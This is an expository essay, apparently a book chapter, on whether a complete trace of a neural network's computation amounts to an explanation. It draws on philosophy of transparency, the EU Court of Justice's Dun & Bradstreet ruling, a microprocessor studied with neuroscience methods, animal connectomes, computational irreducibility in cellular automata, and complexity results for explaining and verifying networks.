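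Creel divides transparency into three kinds, which apply to the three-neuron network as follows.

| Transparency | What somebody knows | In the three-neuron network |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which algorithm the program follows | Find how far a exceeds b, count a negative result as zero, and add b |
| Structural | How the code carries out that algorithm | h1 supplies the excess; h2 and h3 together carry b |
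| Run | What happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data | On (3, 5), the neurons gave 0, 5 and 0, and the output was 5 |

A complete trace gives run transparency, or most of it. One of Creel's examples is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data. Nobody could find such a fault by studying the algorithm or the code. Suppose a stray particle changed h1 from 0 to 4 on the input (3, 5). The output would be 9, and the trace would contain a 4 where the weights and the input should produce a 0.

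But Creel also includes knowledge of where the data came from, which a trace leaves out. She cites software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending partly from their number of prior arrests, in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race. A trace would contain the number of arrests but not how the police came to make them.

Creel doesn't think the trace also gives functional transparency. With the weights and an image, she says, one could in principle follow thousands of neurons through every layer and predict how the network will classify the image, but it would still be unclear why the classification was right. Researchers know the algorithm used to train the network, but not the algorithm the network learned.

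Creel is right that tracing is not enough, but functional transparency is sometimes achievable. A little algebra recovers the small network's algorithm from its weights. How much work this takes depends on the network.

On Creel's account, a person can also have functional transparency without a trace. LIME, a program that generates explanations after the fact, takes one decision by an opaque system and fits a much simpler model to the system's behaviour on similar cases. For a medical diagnosis, it might report that sneezing and headache without fatigue pointed to flu. The diagnostic system never produced this list, but Creel counts it as a form of functional transparency and observes that doctors could do nothing with a step-by-step record of the original system. That classification seems generous, since a summary of behaviour on similar cases is not the algorithm the system follows. Still,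 a doctor can use the list, unlike the trace.

### Working through a model by hand

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton set a stricter human standard in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses this standard. It applies the standard to decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching questions, by limiting their depth, and also to programs that search for short formulas.

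The three-neuron network is simulatable, but an 8-billion-weight language model is not. This standard limits only a network's size, so a person could step through Myrisiotis's network with pencil and paper without ever learning of the hexagon identity.

Creel argues that being able to follow one path through a program does not make the program transparent, since the one easy path might be the one that immediately produces an error message. Nobody can follow every path if the possible inputs are endless. Simulating the system by hand only repeats its computation at human speed. She argues that a person needs to know how the system's parts fit together to know how it will treat inputs in general.

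### A court considers a list of all the steps

A version of this question has reached a court. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. European data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. It said that trade secrecy protected it from telling her more.

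An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. CK went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert's list came close to a complete trace of a small computation. It included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value.

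The Vienna court then asked the EU Court of Justice what the law required. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step was enough, because neither is "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". However complex the calculation, the agency had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that let CK understand which of her data it had used.

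The court suggested, as one possibility, telling CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the small network were choosing between bids, and the bid of 3 lost to the bid of 5, such an explanation might be "you would have won with any bid above 5". The loser can act on that explanation or dispute it without knowing about h1, but the trace of the losing bid does not contain it.

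The words "actually applied" matter as much as the demand for brevity. CK had already received information that was short and easy to read, but it did not match the assessment that led to her being denied the contract. The court said the agency must explain the difference. If a company believes the information includes trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

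The judgment interprets a data protection right and does not settle the scientific question. The GDPR requires information to be given in a concise and intelligible form, and the court reasoned that people need to understand a decision in order to contest it. A defender of the ontic conception could accept the judgment and still hold that a description of all the steps explains CK's score. The court also left CK's own dispute to the Austrian courts, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

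Data Protection Report, a legal blog, says it is unclear what companies must provide when their own developers may not fully understand how a model reaches a decision. It also mentions research by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority on explanations of credit decisions. Participants who received more information about an algorithm's inner workings showed worse judgement on average, which suggests that extra detail can hinder some readers.

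### When the user is a machine

So far we have assumed a human reader. Humphreys thought philosophers should give up that assumption, at least for some sciences, because computers now exceed people as sources of knowledge there. He defines opacity relative to an agent, so a process that is opaque to a person may be transparent to a machine. The Alignment Research Center works with a similar notion of understanding, in which an algorithm uses the explanation.

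The length of a trace is only part of the problem, however, because giving it to a machine that can handle the length is not enough to explain the network's behaviour. A computer can quickly process and store all 1.6 × 10¹³ operations in our example. If it does nothing further, then like the student who memorised the proof, it can repeat that one run but cannot work out what would happen if anything changed.

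Suppose a program studies a language model and builds an account of it consisting of a hundred million rules, which no person could read. When researchers ask the program what the model will do with a new kind of request, or which weights to change to stop some behaviour, its answers are always right. Who has understood the model?

The researchers have gained little or no understanding of the model. Wilkenfeld says that knowing which button to press, or whom to ask, is not understanding. But he gives people some credit for work they do with computers. For example, the astronomer Saul Perlmutter understands a certain type of supernova partly because he remembers the results of calculations that he could not redo unaided. Researchers who put thousands of questions to the program might similarly learn what sort of answer to expect. They would then understand something about the model, but that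 understanding would come from the answers rather than the hundred million rules.

Whether the program has understood depends on how it finds its answers. If it runs the language model every time, it is only replaying the model's computation. If it works from an account far smaller than the model and gets new cases right, it has the compression that Wilkenfeld requires and the predictive skill that de Regt requires. Wilkenfeld describes understanding as a state of persons, but he remarks in a footnote that God presumably understands things, so a limited human memory cannot be essential to it. De Regt's kind of understanding does not depend on subjective awareness. According to the *Brain Inspired* podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, he and his colleagues have begun work on whether people and machines could share one benchmark for this kind of understanding.

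So on either account, with at most a small amendment to Wilkenfeld's, the program could understand the model even if its users do not. An explanation has to be usable by someone or something, but not necessarily by a person. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* is surely right to predict that scientists would not be satisfied with a machine that merely gave them correct predictions. But their dissatisfaction shows that they want to understand for themselves, not that nothing has been understood.

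A method that predicts a network's behaviour can sometimes also be used by a person. For example, the AI model Astra predicted when a network's outputs would start to repeat, using a method that a person can follow in a few lines. The hundred million rules are different because nobody could pass them on to someone else.

The difference matters in practice for checking whether an AI system is reliable. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that confirming reliability takes a check that does not rest wholly on the system itself, and that until then the check needs humans who understand. People can test the program without reading its rules by comparing its answers with the language model's, but this covers only the inputs they try. They could also write a second program to check the first, which helps most if the second is small enough for a person to read. Lipton's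 standard would then apply to the checker instead of the network.

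## What happened when scientists had complete records of other systems?

Philosophers disagree about whether a complete record is itself an explanation. Researchers can more easily test whether such a record leads them to an explanation they would accept. One test used a computer chip with a design that engineers already understood.

### A chip studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. A group called Visual6502 had photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. A simulator built from these connections records the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and is accurate enough to run video games. Jonas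 and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three "behaviours" of the chip, and simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing.

The researchers already knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like. A processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Engineering students learn this hierarchy, so the researchers tested how much of it each method would recover.

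The researchers first analysed the wiring, using an algorithm for discovering cell types to sort the transistors in one region into groups by their connections. One group stored values in step with the chip's clock, and another controlled when three small memory stores, called registers, exchanged data with a shared set of wires. These roles are real, but all the transistors are physically of one type, and the groups did not bring the researchers close to explaining how the processor works.

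Next they disabled transistors one at a time, by forcing each permanently on (which is not quite ablation), and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, 186 each stopped only one, and 1,565 made no difference. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) The 186 perform simple functions such as addition, which presumably only one of the games needed before its first frame. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors.

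Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by what makes it fire. The researchers counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a firing, then compared firing rates with the brightness of the pixel that Space Invaders had most recently drawn. A few transistors showed a strong preference for a particular brightness, but none of the five they examined is directly involved in setting it. The preference probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

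Correlations were no more helpful. Most pairs of transistors showed little or no correlation, but a model that assumed they switched independently badly mispredicted how often many of them would switch together. The same is true of brain recordings. Averaging the activity over patches of the chip produced rhythms like brain waves, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of whether activity in one patch helps predict activity in another did a little better. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

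Finally, they compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six components that varied over time, choosing six by hand because it gave the most interpretable result. They compared these components with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Two components followed the chip's clock signals, and another tracked whether the chip was reading or writing memory. Without the known signals, they would have had six unlabelled curves, and knowing that the chip has a clock doesn't explain how it adds numbers.

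This kind of compression can work well on a suitable system. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* describes an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, and a related method can learn those dimensions from its spontaneous activity. However, that network is linear, unlike transistors.

### Was it a fair test?

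In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues object that ten seconds of a game with no player is not behaviour, but they also doubt that a record of a full game would have helped. They argue that an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first study where things appear on the screen, how the score changes and what the joystick does, and only then ask how the chip makes this happen. Their objection makes the failure less surprising, but it does not make the record more useful by itself.

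Others object that a chip is not a brain. Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure with a chip doesn't mean that a whole field, working for decades with specialised tools, will fail with the brain. Jonas and Kording accept that the two differ but point out that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. The chip has one type of transistor, no randomness, and far fewer parts than a brain.

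As with the chip, researchers can read and change every value in a neural network, which is the similarity that matters most here. But nobody designed what the network learned, so there may be no simple diagram to recover. The chip test therefore favoured the methods, because a good explanation certainly existed, and they still failed to produce it.

In The Atlantic's *How brain scientists forgot that brains have owners*, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste gave a different reason for the field's slow progress. He said researchers have been unable to record whole circuits, and compared this to watching television one pixel at a time. Incomplete recordings may well have slowed the study of brains, but they can't explain the failure on the chip, where the researchers had a complete record.

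Better experiments might have succeeded, as Jonas and Kording say. They would have learned more from disabling transistors if they had made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022), Fakhar and Hilgetag improved the method in another way, using a small neural network that plays Space Invaders. The network scores 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. Deleting its neuron 0 and all 11 of that neuron's connections did almost no harm. But cutting only the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection.

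To resolve this, they deleted many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much the part added to the score. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most influential neuron in the network. The averages corrected a mistake, but they measure only how much a part matters. To learn what the parts did, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the network's workings, and they found that the most important connections let two neurons inhibit themselves and each other.

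### The worm and the fly

For decades, biologists have had a different kind of record, a complete wiring diagram (*connectome*) of an animal's nervous system. In the late 1960s, Sydney Brenner chose to study the nematode worm *C. elegans* because it was small and simple enough for its whole nervous system to be reconstructed. According to *Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs*, Brenner's group followed nerve fibres through thousands of microscope images, marking paper prints with coloured pens. They produced the first complete connectome of an animal, which covers 302 neurons.

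The diagram helped biologists analyse the circuits behind several of the worm's behaviours. But *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* (Emmons, 2024) reports that descriptions of the circuits underlying behaviour are still incomplete, and that nobody knows what many of the neurons do.

This is weaker evidence than the chip study, because a wiring diagram contains much less than a complete trace. It shows which neurons connect, but not everything that passes between them. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because neurons also signal to each other outside their synapses, the junctions shown in the diagram. Biologists'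 incomplete understanding of the worm is therefore partly due to missing data, whereas researchers studying a neural network have all the data.

The wiring diagram of the adult fruit fly is far larger, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) turned it into a simulation. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting level. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and the neuron fires if its voltage crosses a threshold. The researchers did not train the model on any task, and the only number they could adjust was the synaptic strength, which was the same for every synapse.

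In the simulation, activating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons also activated a motor neuron that helps extend its feeding tube. With the connection strengths shuffled at random, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the prediction depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They then activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, both in the model and in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did too. The model was right about roughly 95% of the types, though predicting no response every time would have been right about 87%. Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions in all, and 91% agreed with experiment, or 84% excluding these 106.

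A harder test used taste neurons that earlier work had linked to attraction to low salt. The model predicted that activating them would suppress the feeding response, but not when the fly tasted strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

The model failed partly because of what it leaves out. Every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so a neuron that works by inhibiting inhibitory neurons has no activity to suppress. Shiu and colleagues suspect this is why the model failed to predict that a cell type called Phantom triggers feeding movements. The model also omits the fly's internal state and signalling by neuropeptides, and the researchers do not expect its absolute firing rates to be accurate.

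The simulation also did not reveal what the circuits were for. The researchers chose feeding and antennal grooming because earlier experiments had already identified the sensory neurons at one end and the output neurons at the other. With that knowledge, they used the model to pick out the known intermediate neurons in the grooming circuit. The model also suggested that inhibition could explain why one group of touch-sensitive neurons connects directly to a key grooming neuron but barely activates it, both in the model and in flies. Silencing three inhibitory neurons in the model let the signal through, though nobody had yet tried this in a fly.

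Later work has also started from known behaviour. Flies groom the part of the body that something has touched. Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (*A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, 2026) used a reconstruction of the adult fly brain to study how the head's touch-sensitive bristles connect to the circuits that aim these movements, and found that the wiring follows the layout of the head.

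### Explaining how a network was made

Two years after the chip study, Kording and Timothy Lillicrap proposed that people may understand a trained network through the recipe that produced it, even if its weights have no short description. The recipe consists of an architecture (how the units connect), an objective (the score that training tries to improve) and a learning rule (how training adjusts the weights). Each can be written in a few equations.

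The weights hold what the network learned from its training data, and Lillicrap and Kording think much of this can't be compressed because the world is full of arbitrary facts. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which they probably weren't born knowing. Attempts to compress networks that recognise everyday images had mostly stalled at about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even those compressed networks were not readable.

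They also reject a popular analogy between brains and gases. Temperature and pressure can summarize the behaviour of a vast number of atoms because the atoms are interchangeable, but each cell in a brain may be unique and reflect the animal's whole past.

The recipe is useful because engineers can vary it to build networks for other tasks, which they could hardly do with the weights alone. In Salmon's terms, it is an etiological explanation because it describes the earlier causes that produced the network's weights.

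The training recipe explains much less about one particular network. For example, the image classifier that associated snow with wolves was presumably rewarded for correct labels, and snow was a cue that worked in its training photographs. This explains how the mistake could arise, but ears and muzzles would have worked too. The same recipe, started from different random weights, might have produced a classifier that relied on them more. To find out which cue this classifier uses, someone has to test it or examine its internal computation. A theory of training that predicted which cues a network will adopt would explain more about individual networks than the recipe alone does.

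Even the partial explanation relies on the training photographs, which are not in the compact part of the recipe. Lillicrap and Kording recognise that someone could hear a description of every training image and its label and still not grasp the whole. They also concede that they cannot explain how a network chooses one Go move over another.

### Knowing what to look for

The record of the 6502 was enough to run Donkey Kong, and the fly's wiring diagram, with some added assumptions, was enough for a rough but useful simulation. Someone can run either simulation without knowing what an adder or a feeding circuit is for, but explaining the systems required a hypothesis about function. For example, an engineer had already used such a hypothesis to explain part of the chip from the same Visual6502 data.

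In *The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013), Ken Shirriff explains how the 6502 detects when a sum is out of range. The chip can treat eight bits as a number from −128 to 127, with the top bit marking negative numbers. Adding 80 and 80 then gives a pattern that reads as −96, so the chip needs to signal this to the program. The error happens when two positive numbers give a negative result, or two negative numbers a positive one, so the signal depends on the top bits of the two numbers and the carry into the top position. Shirriff identifies three logic gates that combine these inputs, shows how seven transistors form the gates, and points them out on a photograph of the silicon.

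A trace of the 6502 would contain every voltage in this circuit but not the convention that the top bit means "negative", because the programmer decides whether the same eight bits stand for a negative number or for 160.

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) applies this lesson to neural networks. Some interpretability researchers want to work upwards from a network's smallest parts without prior theories. Vilas and colleagues reply that these researchers still have to choose which parts to study and which behaviours to test, and that unstated assumptions are harder to check.

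However, a hypothesis about function can't replace the record. In 1948, Jeffress proposed how an animal could locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. Signals from each ear would travel along delay lines to neurons that respond when both signals arrive together. Researchers later largely confirmed this model in barn owls, and Krakauer and colleagues doubt that recordings and anatomy alone would have led to such a full explanation. But gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm, and biologists could not have learned that from the problem alone.

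## Can a network's behaviour be worked out more cheaply than by running it?

Jonas and Kording's methods failed on a chip that certainly had a short explanation, but some processes may not have one. If predicting what a process will do takes at least as much work as running it, a complete record of the run may be the best available account of it.

### Processes without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find its state after n steps is, in effect, to carry out all n steps. His usual examples are elementary cellular automata, each of which is a row of cells, set to 0 or 1, with a rule that produces the next row. Each new cell depends only on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered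 from 0 to 255.

Some of these rules have a shortcut. Under rule 102, each new cell is the sum of the cell above it and that cell's right-hand neighbour, except that 1 + 1 counts as 0. After two steps, a cell is the sum of three starting cells with the middle one counted twice, so the middle one cancels out. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) shows that after 2ⁿ steps, a cell is the sum of just two starting cells, the one in its own position and the one 2ⁿ places to the right. To find one cell after 1,024 steps, a program that works row by row needs 524,800 updates, but this formula needs one addition.

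Rule 30 looks no more complicated. A new cell copies the left neighbour of the cell above if that cell and its right neighbour are both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite of the left neighbour. From a single 1, the first five rows are:

```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
```

Rule 30's centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and nobody has found a formula for it like the one for rule 102. Wolfram (2019) reported in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that the column does not start to repeat within the first billion steps, which contain 500,025,038 ones and 499,974,962 zeros. He offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the column, including whether finding its nth cell takes at least about n operations. Even if it does, there might be a much faster method than running the rule, which takes about n² operations.

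Two papers from September 2026 made some progress but left the question open. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out one kind of small shortcut by showing that a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states, would need at least 8,191 states to produce the nth cell of the centre column by reading n in binary from the last digit. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) gives formulas for quickly computing the cells along any one diagonal of the pattern. But the measured formulas grow from 105 terms for the 20th diagonal to 64,939 for the 44th, and the centre column crosses a new diagonal at every step.

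More is known about rule 110, under which a new cell is 1 if the cell above or its right neighbour is 1, unless all three cells above are 1. Matthew Cook proved that this rule is *universal*, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. A method that predicted the rule's results much faster than running it, for every starting row, would therefore speed up every program. Computer scientists have proved that some problems cannot be sped up this way.

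Whether universality makes rule 110 irreducible depends on the definition of irreducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), say it does, and that they know of no other elementary rule that has been proven irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye, in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), list it with rule 30 among the unproven candidates, because they consider only the run that starts from a single 1, whereas universality concerns all possible starting rows.

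### A stricter definition

Zwirn and Delahaye also point out that Wolfram's definition, taken literally, is too easy to get around. Suppose a program computes slightly altered versions of the first n rows and corrects only the last one. It never goes through the automaton's own rows, so the automaton would count as reducible, even though the program saves no work.

Their own definition starts with a function f, such as "the nth row of rule 30". The fastest program that writes out f(1) through f(n) takes time T(n). Another program *approximates* step-by-step computation if, on its way to f(n), it produces intermediate results from which one fixed procedure can recover each earlier value in much less than T(n)/n, the average time per step. The function is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n is an approximation in this sense.

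Zwirn and Delahaye then prove that no program can compute an irreducible function more than a constant factor faster than the step-by-step program. Any program for such a function produces intermediate results. Applying the recovery procedure to them at each of the n steps adds little time and gives a program that writes out all the values in order. By assumption, no such program takes less time than T(n).

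The definition has to cover all n, because for any single n the fastest program just prints the answer. Zwirn and Delahaye had no proven example of an irreducible function. Besides the two automata, their candidates included the nth prime number and 2ⁿ written in base 10.

Skipping the earlier steps of a computation does not necessarily save work. For example, until the 1990s people assumed that computing the nth digit of π required computing all the previous ones. Simon Plouffe found a way to avoid this in 1995, but Wolfram notes that the work still grows at least in proportion to n.

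The philosopher Mark Bedau used a similar idea in 1997 to define *weak emergence*. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and starting conditions, but only by simulation. The R-pentomino, a five-cell pattern in the two-dimensional automaton called the Game of Life, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles. People found this number by running the pattern.

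In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), Bedau described weakly emergent features as having explanations that nobody can compress. On this account, a simulation explains the result because it follows every cause in order, and a complete trace would be as good an explanation of such a feature as anyone could have. But showing that a network's behaviour is weakly emergent would require a proof that it has no derivation shorter than the simulation, and nobody has proved that even for the centre column of rule 30.

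### Predicting less than everything

Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that nobody could understand an irreducible process, because understanding requires being able to predict the outcome or at least anticipate it intuitively. Israeli and Goldenfeld had already argued that people rarely need to predict every detail, which is a reason to doubt this claim.

Israeli and Goldenfeld divide an automaton's row into blocks of N cells and label the blocks, giving some different blocks the same label. They then check whether the labels follow a rule of their own. If they do, blocks with the same labels always lead to the same label N steps later, even if their cells differ, and a researcher can run the rule for the labels and ignore the cells. Physicists call this *coarse-graining*.

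Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells, labelling a block 1 if all its cells were 1 and 0 otherwise. The labels follow rule 128, under which a new cell is 1 only if all three cells above it are 1. A solid stretch of 1s therefore shrinks from both ends at a constant rate, so it is easy to calculate when it will vanish. The labels contain no information about smaller patterns.

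Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, and they did not know whether more computing power would have helped.

Coarse-graining is an exact case of Woodward's conditional irrelevance. Once we fix the labels, changes to the cells that preserve those labels make no difference to any later label, though they can make a large difference to later cells. Sometimes merging two blocks under one label loses nothing that affects the automaton's later course, but then the simplified automaton is as complex as the original. To turn a complex automaton into a simple one, Israeli and Goldenfeld had to discard differences that affect later cells, sometimes without limit in space and time.

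The coarse description of rule 110 leaves out almost all the detail. Under this rule, the pattern 01010 can appear only in the starting row. Labelling that block 1 and all other blocks of five cells 0 gives rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step. So an irreducible automaton has a coarse description that is trivial to predict, but the description predicts only that one pattern will never reappear. When Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to keep more of the detail, they simplified the automaton much less. With blocks of 11 cells, they could eliminate only 463 of the 2,048 possible labels.

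Israeli and Goldenfeld argue in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. They searched for any labels that would work, so the resulting description may not answer the particular question a researcher usually has in mind.

Some exact claims can also be proved about processes that look irreducible. In Rule 30, two neighbouring columns determine everything to their left. As Wolfram recounts, Erica Jen proved in 1986, without simulating any steps, that no two columns of the pattern can ever both become periodic. If they did, everything to their left would have to repeat too, which is incompatible with the starting row.

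### From automata to networks

Wolfram believes that trained neural networks also rely on irreducible computation. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he replaced the network with a grid in which each cell could follow either of two automaton rules. A program searched for a grid that would produce a pattern surviving for exactly 50 steps. It changed the cells' rules at random, one at a time, and kept each change that did not make the result worse.

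The program reached this goal easily, and different random changes led to different solutions. A person can solve the problem by placing a single cell of the second rule in the right position, but the program does not normally find this solution. Most of the grids it found seemed to work by chance. Wolfram concludes that training picks out complicated computations that happen to give the right results, so we should not expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a machine learning system does.

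These experiments are good evidence that training need not find the simplest solution. They are weaker evidence that the solutions it finds have no explanation, because Wolfram concludes this largely from being unable to see a mechanism in the pictures. Someone looking at the activations of Myrisiotis's network for six numbers would not see the hexagon identity either. The strict definition of irreducibility also does not apply to a grid that runs for a fixed number of steps.

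It also does not apply to a forward pass, because the network's size and the length of the text fix the number of steps. To find out what a language model will do with one short text, anyone can just run the model. Shortcuts matter when the output is long, or when a claim covers inputs on which nobody has run the model.

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Producing a long output is therefore a repeated process, like running a cellular automaton. Suppose a model with 8 billion weights correctly writes out a thousand rows of the cellular automaton rule 30. There may be no shortcut to the last row, but applying the rule directly takes far less computation than running the model. It takes about a million cell updates, whereas the model would need at least 1.6 × 10¹³ operations, even if it could write each row as a single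 token.

Someone who knew that the model was following rule 30 could predict its output with less than one ten-millionth of the computation needed to run it. Even if a task is irreducible, the network's own computation may not be, because the network may do the task very inefficiently. The prediction assumes that the model would make no mistakes in a run that nobody has carried out.

Claims about all inputs are even harder to establish. There are far too many inputs to run, so the only way is to reason from the weights. Researchers have tried this with compact proofs, which take much less computation than checking every input, and with estimates deduced from a network's structure.

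### Why a much simpler account must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that an explanation covering every input must disagree with the network on at least one of them if it is simpler than the network by more than a fixed constant. Rao measures the complexity of a function by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes it. If the explanation and the network agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the explanation's short program would also compute the network's behaviour. The network would then be no more complex than the explanation.

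This limit depends on the shortest program that reproduces the network's behaviour, which may be much shorter than the network's list of weights. If an engineer added a billion idle neurons to the three-neuron network, "return the larger number" would still describe its behaviour exactly. No general method can calculate the length of the shortest program, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, so we cannot use the theorem to determine whether a particular explanation of a trained network is too short.

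The theorem also does not show how often a simpler explanation will be wrong. Rao claims that for a function chosen at random, nearly any explanation shorter than the full table of outputs will be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. But the proof's counting argument works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, and somewhat longer ones can be wrong on fewer than a quarter of inputs. In any case, networks trained on text or photographs are not random functions.

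An account that is sometimes wrong can still explain a network's behaviour. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits. Given the input (1, −10²⁰), the small network should add 1 to 10²⁰ at h1, but the computer rounds the result back to 10²⁰. The output is then 0, although the larger number is 1. So "the network returns the larger number" is not always true when the network runs on a computer. It is still a good explanation, because the algebra shows why it is right on ordinary inputs, and we know it can fail when rounding changes a − b.

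We can tolerate errors like this because we know where they occur. Rao's theorem guarantees only that there is an error somewhere, and in a safety-critical system the explanation may fail on the input that matters most.

Another option is to explain the network's behaviour on fewer inputs. Rao shows that, for a given length, the best explanation of a network's behaviour near one input is on average at least as accurate as the best explanation of its behaviour everywhere. For example, "the output is a" is shorter than the full identity and exactly right whenever a is larger than b.

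Cheng (2026) goes further in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, concluding that the valuable abilities of language models must be the ones that human-readable rules cannot capture. If such rules could fully describe a language model, Cheng argues, they would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that followed if-then rules written by people. Since expert systems are weaker than language models, Cheng infers that no rules can fully describe a language model.

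However, the failure of expert systems shows only the limits of rules that people wrote by interviewing experts. Rules extracted from a trained network might do much better, and a set that matched the network on every input would be just as capable. The difficulty is that such rules might have to be too long for anyone to read, and Cheng's argument does not settle whether they would.

### How hard is it to find an explanation?

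Even if a network has a short explanation, finding it may take too much work. Computer scientists have proved several results about how hard this is when every weight is known.

These results use the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A question is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in NP. Most computer scientists assume that no fast method exists for NP-complete questions, but nobody has proved this assumption, which is called P ≠ NP.

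Verifying that a ReLU network is safe can mean checking whether any input within certain limits leads to an output within certain limits, such as a dangerous instruction to an aircraft. *Reluplex*, a 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues, showed that this problem is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no method can solve it quickly for every network. Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer.

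The problem is hard because there are so many combinations of active and inactive neurons. Once we know which ReLU neurons pass on their input and which output zero, the rest is simple algebra. For the three-neuron network, we only need to check four cases, depending on whether b is negative and whether a is smaller than b. A network with 300 ReLU neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues still proved safety properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks of that size, though some of their tests ran out of time.

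In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Pablo Barceló and colleagues studied explanations of single yes-or-no decisions about inputs made up of zeros and ones. They compared ReLU networks with two kinds of model that people usually consider easier to interpret: decision diagrams, which reach a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, and linear models, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold.

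| What someone wants to know | Decision diagram | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| The smallest set of input values that guarantees the decision | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in missing values give "yes" | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

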